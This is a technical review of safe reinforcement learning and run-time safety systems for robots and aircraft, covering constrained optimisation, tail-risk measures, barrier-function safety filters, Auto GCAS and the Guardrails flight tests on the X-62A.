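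Simple tasks may not need human intervention. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates interventions automatically from a single demonstration. It reached 100% success at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks.

HIL-SERL's success rate ranges from 10% to 100% across these works, so it seems to depend as much on the task and the operator as on the algorithm. Each comparison also comes from people promoting a rival method. The reduction in human effort is the most convincing finding, because it is large and several groups report it.

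### How corrections can mislead

Human corrections are often late and inconsistent. If a robot arm takes ten commands a second and the operator needs half a second to notice a mistake, the five commands that caused it are stored as the robot's ordinary behavior, and the correction starts from a situation that was already bad. If one operator steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a policy that averages the two paths will hit the obstacle. *GAINS* criticizes earlier methods for assuming reliable feedback when real interventions are "often delayed, inconsistent, or noisy". It also notes that a method that keeps imitating during practice depends more on the quality of its demonstrations. A policy that learns from reward may learn to avoid mistakes in its demonstrations.

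Sometimes the human teacher is wrong altogether. For example, a policy that imitated Loon's staff when they overrode a zigzagging balloon would have learned to avoid a good route.

The learner may also come to rely on rescue. If an operator always steps in before a failure, the learner never experiences the consequences. When rescue carries no penalty, a risky shortcut looks as good as a careful route, and the policy may keep taking it once the operator is gone. Designers can penalize each takeover, but they also have to measure success properly. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if the robot finishes without help, and notes that earlier work also counted assisted attempts. A falling intervention rate may mean the policy is improving, but operators also intervene less when they are tired or have grown used to the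 robot's mistakes.

Automatic overrides also distort learning. A safety filter changes only commands that would breach a limit, and it can turn several different bad commands into the same safe one, so the learner can't tell which was worse. An adaptive controller may even treat the filter's correction as a disturbance and try to counteract it. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (Raguse, Kracke and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by applying the same correction to the reference model that defines how the aircraft should behave. The correction cancels out of the error that the learner tries to reduce, leaving only the effects of inaccuracies in the aircraft model. The paper evaluates the design on a simulated aircraft.

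### Frozen and adapting policies

The great advantage of a frozen policy is that the controller that flies is the one that was tested. Engineers can run it thousands of times in simulation, reproduce a failure and put the same version on every machine. A network with frozen weights can still adapt if it has memory, as the policy of Verraest and colleagues did when its battery weakened. Raguse and colleagues give their network a stack of recent observations for the same purpose. But such a policy can be expected to recognize only the kinds of change that occurred in training.

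DLR (2026) describes its uncrewed PROTEUS aircraft, which combines the two approaches. The aircraft has a shape-changing wing, and its controller was trained on simulated damage but keeps adjusting its internal models in flight. The first flights mainly checked that the aircraft was airworthy and that its systems worked together, so they provide little evidence of how well it would cope with real damage.

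Learning during operation makes most sense when conditions change in ways nobody could simulate and the controller must adapt immediately. But Konatala and colleagues point out that the controller has to keep disturbing the aircraft a little to learn about it, and that a learner quick enough to detect damage may also react to turbulence and sensor noise. For slow wear, it seems safer to collect data during use, retrain between missions and test the new version before it flies. Similarly, the robot arms learn under supervision and are evaluated after training.

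The remaining use is in emergencies, for which Konatala and colleagues suggest their learner as a "potential lifeline" alongside a conventional controller. In the trials, it started from steady flight and needed at least 20 seconds of preset movements before it took control. A badly damaged aircraft might not survive this, so the learner would probably have to be running already when the damage occurred. In the flap trials, which come closest to testing this, the learner coped with the small change but failed both times with the large one.

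## Safety limits in the training objective and the controller's structure

The team on the Cessna Citation could disengage a learner that went wrong. Designers can also make the learner itself safer by changing what it maximizes in training or by limiting the commands it can give.

### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the machine breaches a limit. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form as a baseline:

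$$r_k^{\text{pen}} = r_k^{\text{task}} - \lambda\, \mathbf{1}\{\mathbf{x}_{k+1} \notin \mathcal{S}\}$$

The penalty applies when the next state lies outside the safe set S. The weight λ is hard to choose, and the paper's two versions set it at 1 and at 1,000.

Suppose a careful lap earns a racing drone 50 points on average, with a 1% risk of a crash, and cutting a corner earns 60 points, with a 3% risk. If the penalty for a crash is less than 500 points, cutting the corner scores better. If the penalty is more than 5,000, even the careful lap scores below zero on average, and the best policy is never to take off. Careful flying is the best choice only between those values. If the risks were 10% and 12% instead, no penalty would make careful flying the best choice.

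Some real tasks resemble that last case. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest that preserved 75% of the unpenalized return. In a simulated driving task, even the smallest weight reduced the return below that threshold.

A well-weighted penalty in the training objective can keep an agent within its safety limits. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a simulated four-legged robot trained without penalties tilted by more than 30 degrees, and its estimated probability of a violation was 0.85. One well-chosen fixed penalty kept it within its limits throughout learning, as did two methods that recalculate the weights during training. But a penalty doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within its limits. Loon's policy often broke power-safety limits in the public simulator, although its reward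 discouraged risky battery use.

### A separate budget for safety

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps safety out of the reward. Each step has a reward r and a separate cost c, such as 1 for every step that a robot spends in a forbidden area. The designer sets a limit d on the expected total cost and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; J_C(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_C = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

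Here J_R is the expected return. The limit is easier to choose than a penalty weight because it has a direct meaning and no one has to decide how many laps a crash is worth.

Lagrangian methods solve this problem with a penalty whose weight adjusts itself. The weight λ is now called a multiplier:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

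If the measured cost is 35, the limit is 25 and the step size η is 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.1. It keeps rising until training produces a policy that earns less reward but keeps the cost within the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these methods usually train a second value network, called a cost critic, to predict future cost.

The multiplier update is itself a feedback loop. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that it acts like the integral term of a PID controller. It tends to oscillate and overshoot, and the agent breaks the limit while this happens. They added proportional and derivative terms and reported better results. However, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of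 tuning. Researchers are still working on reducing the oscillation, for example in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026). The method also has a built-in delay. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for any fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero until the average cost exceeds the limit, so the penalty responds to violations that have already happened.

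Constrained policy optimization (CPO), from 2017, is instead designed to keep the policy within the limit at every update. It searches near the current policy for the best one predicted to meet the limit. These predictions are approximate. In the benchmark *GUARD* (2023), methods of this type kept their rewards high but were generally less safe than Lagrangian methods.

### Why an average is not a guarantee

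Suppose two policies each fly 100 times. One incurs a cost of 1, say a scratched propeller, on every flight. The other incurs no cost on 99 flights and a cost of 100, say a lost aircraft, on the remaining one. Both average 1, so both satisfy a limit of d = 1 and have the same effect on the multiplier, but their owner would not consider them equally safe.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the difference by averaging only the worst fraction α of outcomes:

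$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du$$

Here F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of flights do not exceed. For the worst 10% of flights, the steady policy has a CVaR of 1, and the other policy has a CVaR of 10, the average of one flight at 100 and nine at 0. A CVaR limit of 5 would reject the second policy, but a limit of 10 would allow it despite the lost aircraft, because CVaR is also an average. A worst-case limit applies to every flight, or to every moment of every flight. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends such hard limits where a single violation would be catastrophic, and softer ones for training in simulation or for violations that the machine can recover from.

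*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measured these tails for five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, running each trained policy 100 times with a cost budget of 25 per run. In the worst tenth of runs, the cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But nearly all these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so they were not "safe on average" either. The exception was CPO on one task, where its cost averaged 19 over all runs and 139 over the worst tenth. However, it barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

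### The price of limiting the tail

*Saute RL* adds the remaining safety budget z to the policy's observation. The budget starts at 1 and shrinks with every cost:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c_t}{d}$$

Once z falls below zero, a penalty replaces the reward. The policy can therefore learn to be more careful when little of the budget is left. The paper gives these results for a simulated car, recorded during training:

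| Method | Task score | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.9 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 73 |
| Lagrangian, average cost | 2.91 | 16.7 | 64 |
| Lagrangian, CVaR | 2.72 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Remaining budget in the observation | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last method nearly eliminated the cost and gave up only 5% of the score, well within the normal variation between runs.

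Performance can fall much further when hazards are hard to avoid. Tetteh and Fleming tested the same idea and three other strict methods on a task where a robot has to reach goals among many hazards. As the penalties grew, the return fell toward zero, but the robots were still unsafe, with the worst tenth of runs scoring more than 130 on the measure of safety violations.

Simulated robots that had to run without exceeding a speed limit were much easier to make safe. OQ-SAC, an algorithm with a CVaR penalty, kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget in every training run on three of the four speed-limit tasks. On the hopping robot, its return was also more than twice that of a standard Lagrangian method. Standard Lagrangian training with a stricter average limit also produced safe policies, although Tetteh and Fleming tested this with only one training run per setting. They suggest that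 tail limits work when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. On one navigation task, no more than 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were both safe and successful.

Rare events are also hard to learn about because the training data contain few of them. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) trains five cost critics and penalizes actions for which their estimates differ, since a difference may mean that data are scarce. In 175 runs across five tasks, no rival method had both a higher return and a lower CVaR on any task. This is a fairly weak test, since a method passes if it is the best on either measure. Hou and colleagues say that the penalty provides no safety guarantee.

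### Limits built into the controller

Designers can also limit a policy through the structure around it. The simplest way is to bound its outputs, so that no observation, however unusual, can produce a command outside a fixed range. Commands within that range can still have dangerous consequences. For example, a pilot can put an aircraft into a spin using only normal rudder and elevator movements.

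A stronger arrangement lets a classical controller fly the machine and adds a small learned correction:

$$\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{u}_{\text{classical}} + \text{clip}(\mathbf{u}_{\text{learned}},\, -b,\, b)$$

If a rudder can move 30 degrees each way and b is 5 degrees, the classical controller can still produce at least 25 degrees in either direction, whatever the network does. The bound also limits how much the network can improve on the classical controller.

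Raguse and colleagues use a less direct version on their simulated aircraft. Their network adjusts 12 estimates of the errors in the aircraft model rather than moving the control surfaces directly. The classical controller uses these estimates to correct its commands, and software keeps each one within set bounds. When the researchers removed the mechanism that stops the network from counteracting the safety filter, the estimates grew until they reached those bounds, which limited the fault but did not correct it.

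### Recovering a simulated F-18 from a spin

An aircraft in a spin rotates as it falls, and its control surfaces respond in unfamiliar ways. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (Sayyed and Sinha, 2026) compares three controllers for recovering a simulated F-18 from a spin: a learned policy, a classical method called sliding-mode control, and a combination of the two.

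Sliding-mode control merges the error e, its rate of change and its accumulated past, the same ingredients as in PID, into one number:

$$s = \dot{e} + k_1 e + k_2 \int_0^t e\, d\tau$$

It then pushes s toward zero, in a direction that depends on the sign of s. This method can tolerate considerable errors in the aircraft model, but rapid changes in the sign of s can make the control surfaces chatter.

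The combined controller reverses the usual roles. The network supplies the main command, and sliding-mode control supplies the correction:

$$\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{u}_{\text{RL}} + \zeta\, \mathbf{u}_{\text{SMC}}$$

The switch ζ is 1 when an angle is more than about three degrees off target and 0 when the errors are small. The correction turns off at a smaller error than the one that turns it on, to prevent rapid switching. The elevator, ailerons and rudder have hard limits.

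Sayyed and Sinha trained the policy with PPO for 120 million steps of 0.01 seconds, about two weeks of simulated flight. Leaving the flight envelope ended the run and incurred a penalty of 1,000 points. Without this penalty, ending a run early could have improved the score, because a spinning aircraft receives a negative reward at every step.

The learned policy alone recovered fastest, but its commands chattered. Sliding-mode control alone took roughly 8 to 10 seconds longer. The combination was almost as fast as the learned policy, with much smoother commands and the least overshoot in sideslip. The sliding-mode correction helped even more with a policy trained for only 10 million steps, which on its own overshot its target and left the aircraft yawing for a long time. With the correction added, the rotation settled.

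Sayyed and Sinha also started the combined controller from 1,000 random flight conditions. It generally finished within half a degree of the target angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. But they drew the starting conditions from the same ranges as in training and tested only the combined controller this way, so the results don't show which of the three controllers is most robust.

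The stability proof has a gap. It requires

$$\zeta\,\epsilon > \bar{\delta} + \bar{d}$$

where ε is the minimum strength of the correction, and δ̄ and d̄ are upper bounds on the effects of the policy's errors and of outside disturbances. When ζ is 0, the left side is 0 and the condition fails. Near the target, then, the network flies without the guarantee, although the correction returns if the error grows. The proof also assumes that the control surfaces can always deliver the correction, despite their hard limits.

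The comparison used one training run and simplified actuators. The combined controller also had a safety filter that the policy flying alone lacked, and Sayyed and Sinha acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from that filter. The results are a good reason to test the combination on real hardware, but they do not show that it would recover a real aircraft.

### Violations during training

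A policy trained in simulation can break every limit thousands of times and still behave well afterwards. On a real machine, violations during training matter as much as later ones, but most results for CMDP methods describe only the finished policy.

Avoiding violations usually reduces performance somewhat. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), ordinary PPO scored 959 and broke a limit in 4.6% of episodes. With a shield that identified safe actions perfectly, it scored 782 and broke no limits. The paper's method instead uses MPC to estimate which actions are safe. It had no violations during training and outscored PPO with the perfect shield.

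Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, trained a policy on a real remote-controlled race car, using a method called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy, here from a simulator, which acts as a backup. Before each action, the program checks whether

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

The sum is the cost so far in the run. Q_c is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the car takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the two together reach the limit, the cautious policy takes over.

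Between runs, the new policy trains in a learned model of the car. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the new policy then receives only the reward that the cautious policy could be expected to earn from that point. The new policy therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can earn more reward by itself.

The car received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. In five repetitions, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the cautious one, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training. This is stronger evidence than a simulation would provide, because the car had real delays and unpredictable motion. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if the cautious policy really is safe and the learned model's uncertainty estimates are correct. The limit also applies to expected cost, so an occasional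 run can still exceed it. The car returned to a starting position after each run, which a balloon or an aircraft in flight cannot do.

Building the limits into the set of available actions can also keep training safe. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a model of the robot and reports violations close to zero throughout training. But in robot air hockey, faster motion caused small violations because the model left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller.

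## Safety systems that override the controller

Limits set during training make a policy less likely to do something dangerous, but engineers usually cannot prove how a large neural network will respond to every possible observation. Run-time assurance avoids the need for this proof by adding a simpler system that monitors the machine during operation and overrides the policy when necessary.

### Switching to a backup

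A run-time assurance system has four parts. An unverified controller, which may be a learned policy, conventional software or a human pilot, runs the machine in normal operation. A monitor predicts whether the machine is on course to breach a limit. A backup controller can return the machine to a safe condition, and a decision rule determines which controller's commands reach the actuators.

The classic version is the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new control software on a running machine without having to trust it. Sha also helped develop the Real-DRL scheme, whose teacher and student follow the same pattern. In its basic form, the decision rule is

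$$\mathbf{u} = \begin{cases} \mathbf{u}_{\text{unverified}} & \text{if the backup could still recover one step later} \\ \mathbf{u}_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The safety system has to switch to its backup maneuver while recovery is still possible, which can be long before the machine reaches the limit. For example, a jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s loses about 290 m of height during a 5 g pull-up. If it has to roll upright first, it loses another 140 m for each second of rolling. A rule that always switched to the pull-up at 300 m would save a jet that was upright but not one that was upside down.

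This design is attractive because engineers need to verify only the monitor, the backup controller and the decision rule, which can be far simpler than the policy. If those three parts work, a bad policy can still make the mission fail, but it cannot damage the machine.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-tested system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, supervises human pilots. Lockheed Martin, which developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes it in *Auto GCAS*. The system is designed to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often because of disorientation, distraction or loss of consciousness during a hard turn. Such accidents caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

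The software continually compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In one case, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed maneuver. The system began the recovery, and the student woke up and pulled up harder.

Before the system entered service, researchers tested it on 103 flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and, according to the U.S. Air Force, no failures. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave those numbers as minimums in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Aviation Week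 reports that the U.S. Navy is also about to add it to two types of jet.

These saves are better evidence than simulations, since an unconscious pilot in a dive has little chance of surviving without the system. But to calculate a success rate, investigators would also have to count the crashes that the system should have prevented and didn't.

### The cost of false alarms

An override must activate early enough to prevent a crash without interfering with normal flying. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, measured both late and early activation in a system meant for small civilian aircraft. Its monitor predicts the paths of several escape maneuvers, such as a straight climb and climbing turns to either side. The pilot keeps control as long as at least one path clears the terrain by a set margin.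 When the last safe path is about to lose that margin, the decision rule switches control to an autopilot, which flies that maneuver. The pilot regains control once the danger has passed.

Hook and colleagues simulated more than 60,000 randomly chosen situations with a Cessna 172, a common training aircraft. The system prevented a collision 98.45% of the time. Many of the failures occurred in steep mountains at speeds close to a stall, the point at which the wing stops producing enough lift. Climbing left turns failed 3.4% of the time, compared with 1.2% for right turns. The monitor's predictions were less accurate for left turns, so it sometimes misjudged whether one would avoid a collision.

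To measure false alarms, the researchers replayed recordings of 8,241 real Cessna flights through the software. It would have taken over at least once on 34% of the flights, and about twice per flight hour on average. Most of these activations came near runways, where pilots approach the ground on purpose. The software ignores threats inside a rectangle around each runway. In one month of data, this raised the share of flights without an activation from 40% to 66%, but many aircraft still triggered the system just outside the rectangle. Larger rectangles would prevent more false alarms but also remove protection from a larger area.

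The 34% figure is probably somewhat too high. The recordings contained no wind data or bank angles, so Hook and colleagues had to estimate the aircraft's attitude from its track. Some recorded altitudes were also wrong, including two sudden drops to almost zero in a single flight. They judged a few of the activations justified, because a student was practicing emergency landings away from any runway. Even so, pilots would hardly accept an unwanted climb during a landing, and a system that works well in simulation can't protect them if they ignore it or turn it off. Hook and colleagues cite earlier findings that pilots quickly learned to ignore ground-proximity warnings with frequent false alarms, or turned them off altogether.

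### Safety trips on the X-62A

A switching system protects the X-62A jet from experimental software. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot.

The Air Force upgraded the jet's computers in 2022 to run machine-learning agents, but left the safety trips unchanged. As a result, the test pilots could classify every flight with an agent as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying, even though nobody had verified the agents. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, says the trips protect the aircraft very well but can be disconcerting, because "things still look like they're going bad initially".

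Unlike Auto GCAS, which returns control to the pilot it has just overridden, a safety trip takes control from the agent and gives it to someone else. This handover is sensible after an agent has flown the jet to the edge of its limits, but it interrupts the test. An agent that has to fly aggressively, as in a dogfight, would benefit from a system that corrects its commands near a limit and otherwise lets it continue.

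### Safe sets and barrier functions

A safety filter does this by changing a command only as much as necessary. The usual theory starts from a function h of the machine's state **x** that is positive when the machine is within its limits, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. For a minimum altitude, h can simply be the height above that altitude. The safe set contains every state that respects the limit:

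$$\mathcal{C} = \{\mathbf{x} : h(\mathbf{x}) \ge 0\}$$

A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if a machine that starts inside it never leaves. This is a stronger property than every state in the set being safe at the moment. For example, a jet in a steep dive 50 m above the ground is in the set of states with positive altitude, but no controller can keep it there.

Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, explain how to achieve forward invariance by limiting how fast h may fall:

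$$\dot{h}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{u}) \ge -\alpha\big(h(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The machine may approach the limit quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets closer, and at the limit itself h may not fall at all. If some command can always satisfy this condition with a little to spare, h is called a control barrier function. The filter then solves a small optimization problem at each step:

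$$\mathbf{u} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{desired}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{v}) \ge -\alpha\big(h(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

For example, a safety filter could limit a drone's speed toward a wall to α(h) = 0.5h m/s, where h is the drone's distance from the wall in meters. At 10 m, the limit is 5 m/s. If the policy outputs 8 m/s toward the wall, the filter reduces it to 5 m/s, and if the policy outputs 3 m/s, the filter changes nothing. At 2 m, the limit is 1 m/s. If the drone obeys velocity commands instantly, its distance from the wall after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−0.5t), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

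Real machines take time to respond to commands. A pilot's stick movement, for example, changes an aircraft's rotation first, then its direction, then its position, so ḣ may not depend on the current command. Molnar and colleagues therefore built a new barrier function that also accounts for how fast the aircraft is approaching the limit. In simulation, their filter steered an aircraft away from another aircraft and from several geofences, which are virtual boundaries around forbidden airspace.

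Limited control power is a harder problem. If the drone is flying at 28 m/s when it comes within 10 m of the wall, the filter will command an immediate drop to 5 m/s, which no motor can deliver. Engineers can cap the command or relax the safety condition, but Molnar and colleagues note that either change removes the formal guarantee of safety. They left the problem for later work and tuned their controllers to keep the commands reasonable in the simulations.

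### How Guardrails checks for an escape route

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by building the filter around a maneuver the aircraft is known to be able to fly. The system, Guardrails, has a backup maneuver like that of Auto GCAS but phases it in gradually. For the X-62A, the maneuver is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to whichever side is quicker.

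At each step, Guardrails takes the jet's current state and uses a model to predict what would happen if the backup maneuver started immediately. It then finds the smallest safety margin along the predicted path:

$$h_{\min}(\mathbf{x}) = \min\Big\{\, \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\big(\varphi_b(\theta, \mathbf{x})\big),\;\; h_b\big(\varphi_b(T, \mathbf{x})\big) \Big\}$$

Here φ_b(θ, **x**) is the predicted state after θ seconds of the maneuver, and T is the length of the prediction. The last term checks that the maneuver ends in a state that the backup controller can maintain indefinitely, which here means that the turn is complete. If h_min is positive, the jet can complete the maneuver safely from its current state. The set of all such states is forward invariant under the backup controller, because a jet that begins the maneuver from one of them can always finish it.

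For example, a jet in a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ has a turning radius of

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g \tan\varphi}$$

At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, a jet's turn radius is about 2.4 km. If the jet starts this turn while flying straight at a geofence 3 km away, it will come within roughly 650 m of the fence, ignoring the time it needs to roll. The relevant margin is therefore 650 m rather than 3 km. In the flight tests, Guardrails converted distances from the fence into a measure of time to collision, so a faster approach meant a smaller margin. When several limits apply, it uses the smallest margin.

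Guardrails then blends the pilot's or agent's command with the backup command:

$$\mathbf{u} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{desired}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{u}_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\, h_{\min})}$$

The constant β sets how close to the limit the backup command begins to matter. Suppose that β = 2, the pilot wants to roll toward the fence at 60 degrees per second, and the backup maneuver calls for a roll of 20 degrees per second the other way:

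| Smallest margin h_min | Weight of the backup, λ | Resulting roll rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | +59°/s |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | +31°/s |
| 0.14 | 0.76 | about 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | −12°/s |
| 0 | 1 | −20°/s |

The pilot feels increasing resistance instead of a sudden takeover. Blending also takes much less computation than the optimization above, which would require calculating how the whole predicted path changes with each part of the jet's state.

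The drawback is that the formula doesn't distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones. If the pilot in the table rolled away from the fence at 60 degrees per second with a margin of 0.05, the jet would roll away at only about 24 degrees per second. A filter that makes the smallest necessary change would not change that command. The slower roll should be brief, since the margin grows as soon as the jet turns away.

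Singletary and colleagues had earlier tried the method on a quadrotor, with stopping as the backup maneuver. The method brought the drone to a halt from more than 100 km/h before it reached a virtual wall.

### Fourteen tests against a hostile pilot

In September 2024, a human pilot tested Guardrails on the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilot flew 14 test points over five flights and deliberately tried to break the limits. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first time a controller based on barrier functions had run on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

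One test limited the load factor, the force that presses pilots into their seats, to between 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick and requested far more. Guardrails capped the command rather than blending it, which kept the commanded load within the range, but the measured load exceeded the range by fractions of a g. The model treats the jet's response as a simple lag, which never overshoots, but the real response is more complicated.

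In the altitude test, the jet had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet (roughly 5.7 to 6.9 km). The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and later to dive through the floor, and the jet stayed within the limits both times. The weight λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot steered away from the ceiling, λ dropped quickly toward zero.

But the jet bounced gently up and down while the pilot kept pushing toward the floor. Guardrails raised the jet, which increased the margin and gave the pilot more control, and the pilot pushed it down again. A sharper rise in λ or a more forceful backup maneuver would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control near the limit. Singletary and colleagues accepted the bouncing. They also found that Guardrails began to intervene relatively far above the floor, which wasted some usable airspace.

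In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails banked the jet until it flew parallel to the fence, then held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll toward the forbidden side. Later tests combined the limits. In one, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it out of the forbidden area. A level turn at that angle takes about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. In the longest test, which lasted ten minutes and included repeated attempts to break the limits, the jet never crossed the fence or went below the floor.

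Singletary and colleagues report that all 14 test points succeeded. That is fair for altitude and position, but the aircraft slightly exceeded its load limit, so they evidently counted small overshoots as successes. The results are still impressive, because the system had to control a real fighter with a very simple model while the pilot tried to defeat it.

No AI agent flew in any of these tests. Singletary and colleagues write that Guardrails supervises both human pilots and AI controllers, and the X-62A can fly under either, but their flights are evidence only for human pilots. A learned policy could behave quite differently from a human pilot. It can change its commands much faster, and the Delft drone's early policy switched its motors between extremes almost constantly. Guardrails' backup turn also assumes that the jet is banked less than 90 degrees, but an agent in a dogfight might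 well fly upside down. A policy that had never trained with the filter might also respond badly when the jet stopped following its commands.

More recent tests have come closer to this combination. Kohler (2026), in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes an April 2026 program that put an outside developer's autonomous agent on the X-62A and tested enhanced safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-chosen limits. Kohler gives no results for the rules and does not say whether they were based on Guardrails.

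### What the guarantee covers

The mathematical guarantee applies to the jet in the model, which is a single point that flies in still air and always points in its direction of travel. Singletary and colleagues argue that filters built on simple models have worked on drones and walking robots, and that theoretical results can extend the guarantee to the full machine if the model's errors are small enough. The load overshoots were a small, harmless example of such an error. An aircraft with a damaged wing might be unable to fly the backup turn, and the calculated margin would then be wrong.

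The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the machine's position. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). A position error or a hill missing from the database could therefore make a dangerous path look clear. Bad data can cause false alarms too, as with the sudden altitude drops in the Cessna recordings. If the filter uses the same measurements as the policy, one fault can disable both. When the Delft drone's accelerometers saturated, its position estimate became badly wrong. A filter using that estimate could have calculated a safe margin until the drone crashed. Separate sensors for the filter would help, but they add weight and cost.

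The filter enforces only the limits on its list. In some of the Guardrails tests, the jet lost speed rapidly because the system did not control airspeed and had no limits on pitch or angle of attack. It could have enforced every limit on altitude and position while the jet slowed toward a stall. Singletary and colleagues propose adding those missing limits and one on distance from nearby aircraft, which the tested version ignored. Without that limit, the backup turn could lead to a collision. The list can be long even for a single aircraft, as with the X-62A's 200 safety trips.

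Each new limit can also conflict with the others. In one of the combined tests, the pilot pulled up hard near the altitude floor, and Guardrails held the load to 4 g. This was harmless because the floor was imaginary, but it could be fatal above real ground. The diving jet from the earlier example loses about 290 m in a 5 g pull-up and 380 m at 4 g, so a load limit meant to protect the pilot could prevent the 5 g pull-up that Auto GCAS would use to avoid a crash.

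### Who should have the last word

In these systems the machine supervises the person, which is the reverse of what people usually expect. This is clearly right when the pilot is unconscious, and reasonable when there is too little time to consult anyone. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s loses 280 m of height during two seconds of hesitation, about as much as it loses in the pull-up itself.

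A conscious pilot who disagrees with the system may have information that the system lacks. The pilot may see a runway and realize that the altitude reading is wrong, or may need to cross a geofence to avoid another aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, showed the danger of making an automatic system hard to override. In each crash, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor.

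Pilots can override Auto GCAS and disengage NASA's system for small aircraft. The Guardrails pilot could also take back control, and did so at the end of one test. An override that requires a deliberate action works well when the pilot is either unconscious, and so can't use it, or alert enough to use it properly. It works less well for a disoriented pilot, who may feel certain that the aircraft is climbing when it is diving and switch off the system even though it is correct.

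How easily a pilot should be able to override the safety system probably depends on how bad a breach would be. A pilot who crosses a geofence can usually turn around, so there is little reason to deny them an override. A pilot can't undo hitting the ground, which justifies making the override harder to use by accident, provided that false alarms are rare. NASA's system similarly puts human safety first, then avoiding damage to property, then the mission.

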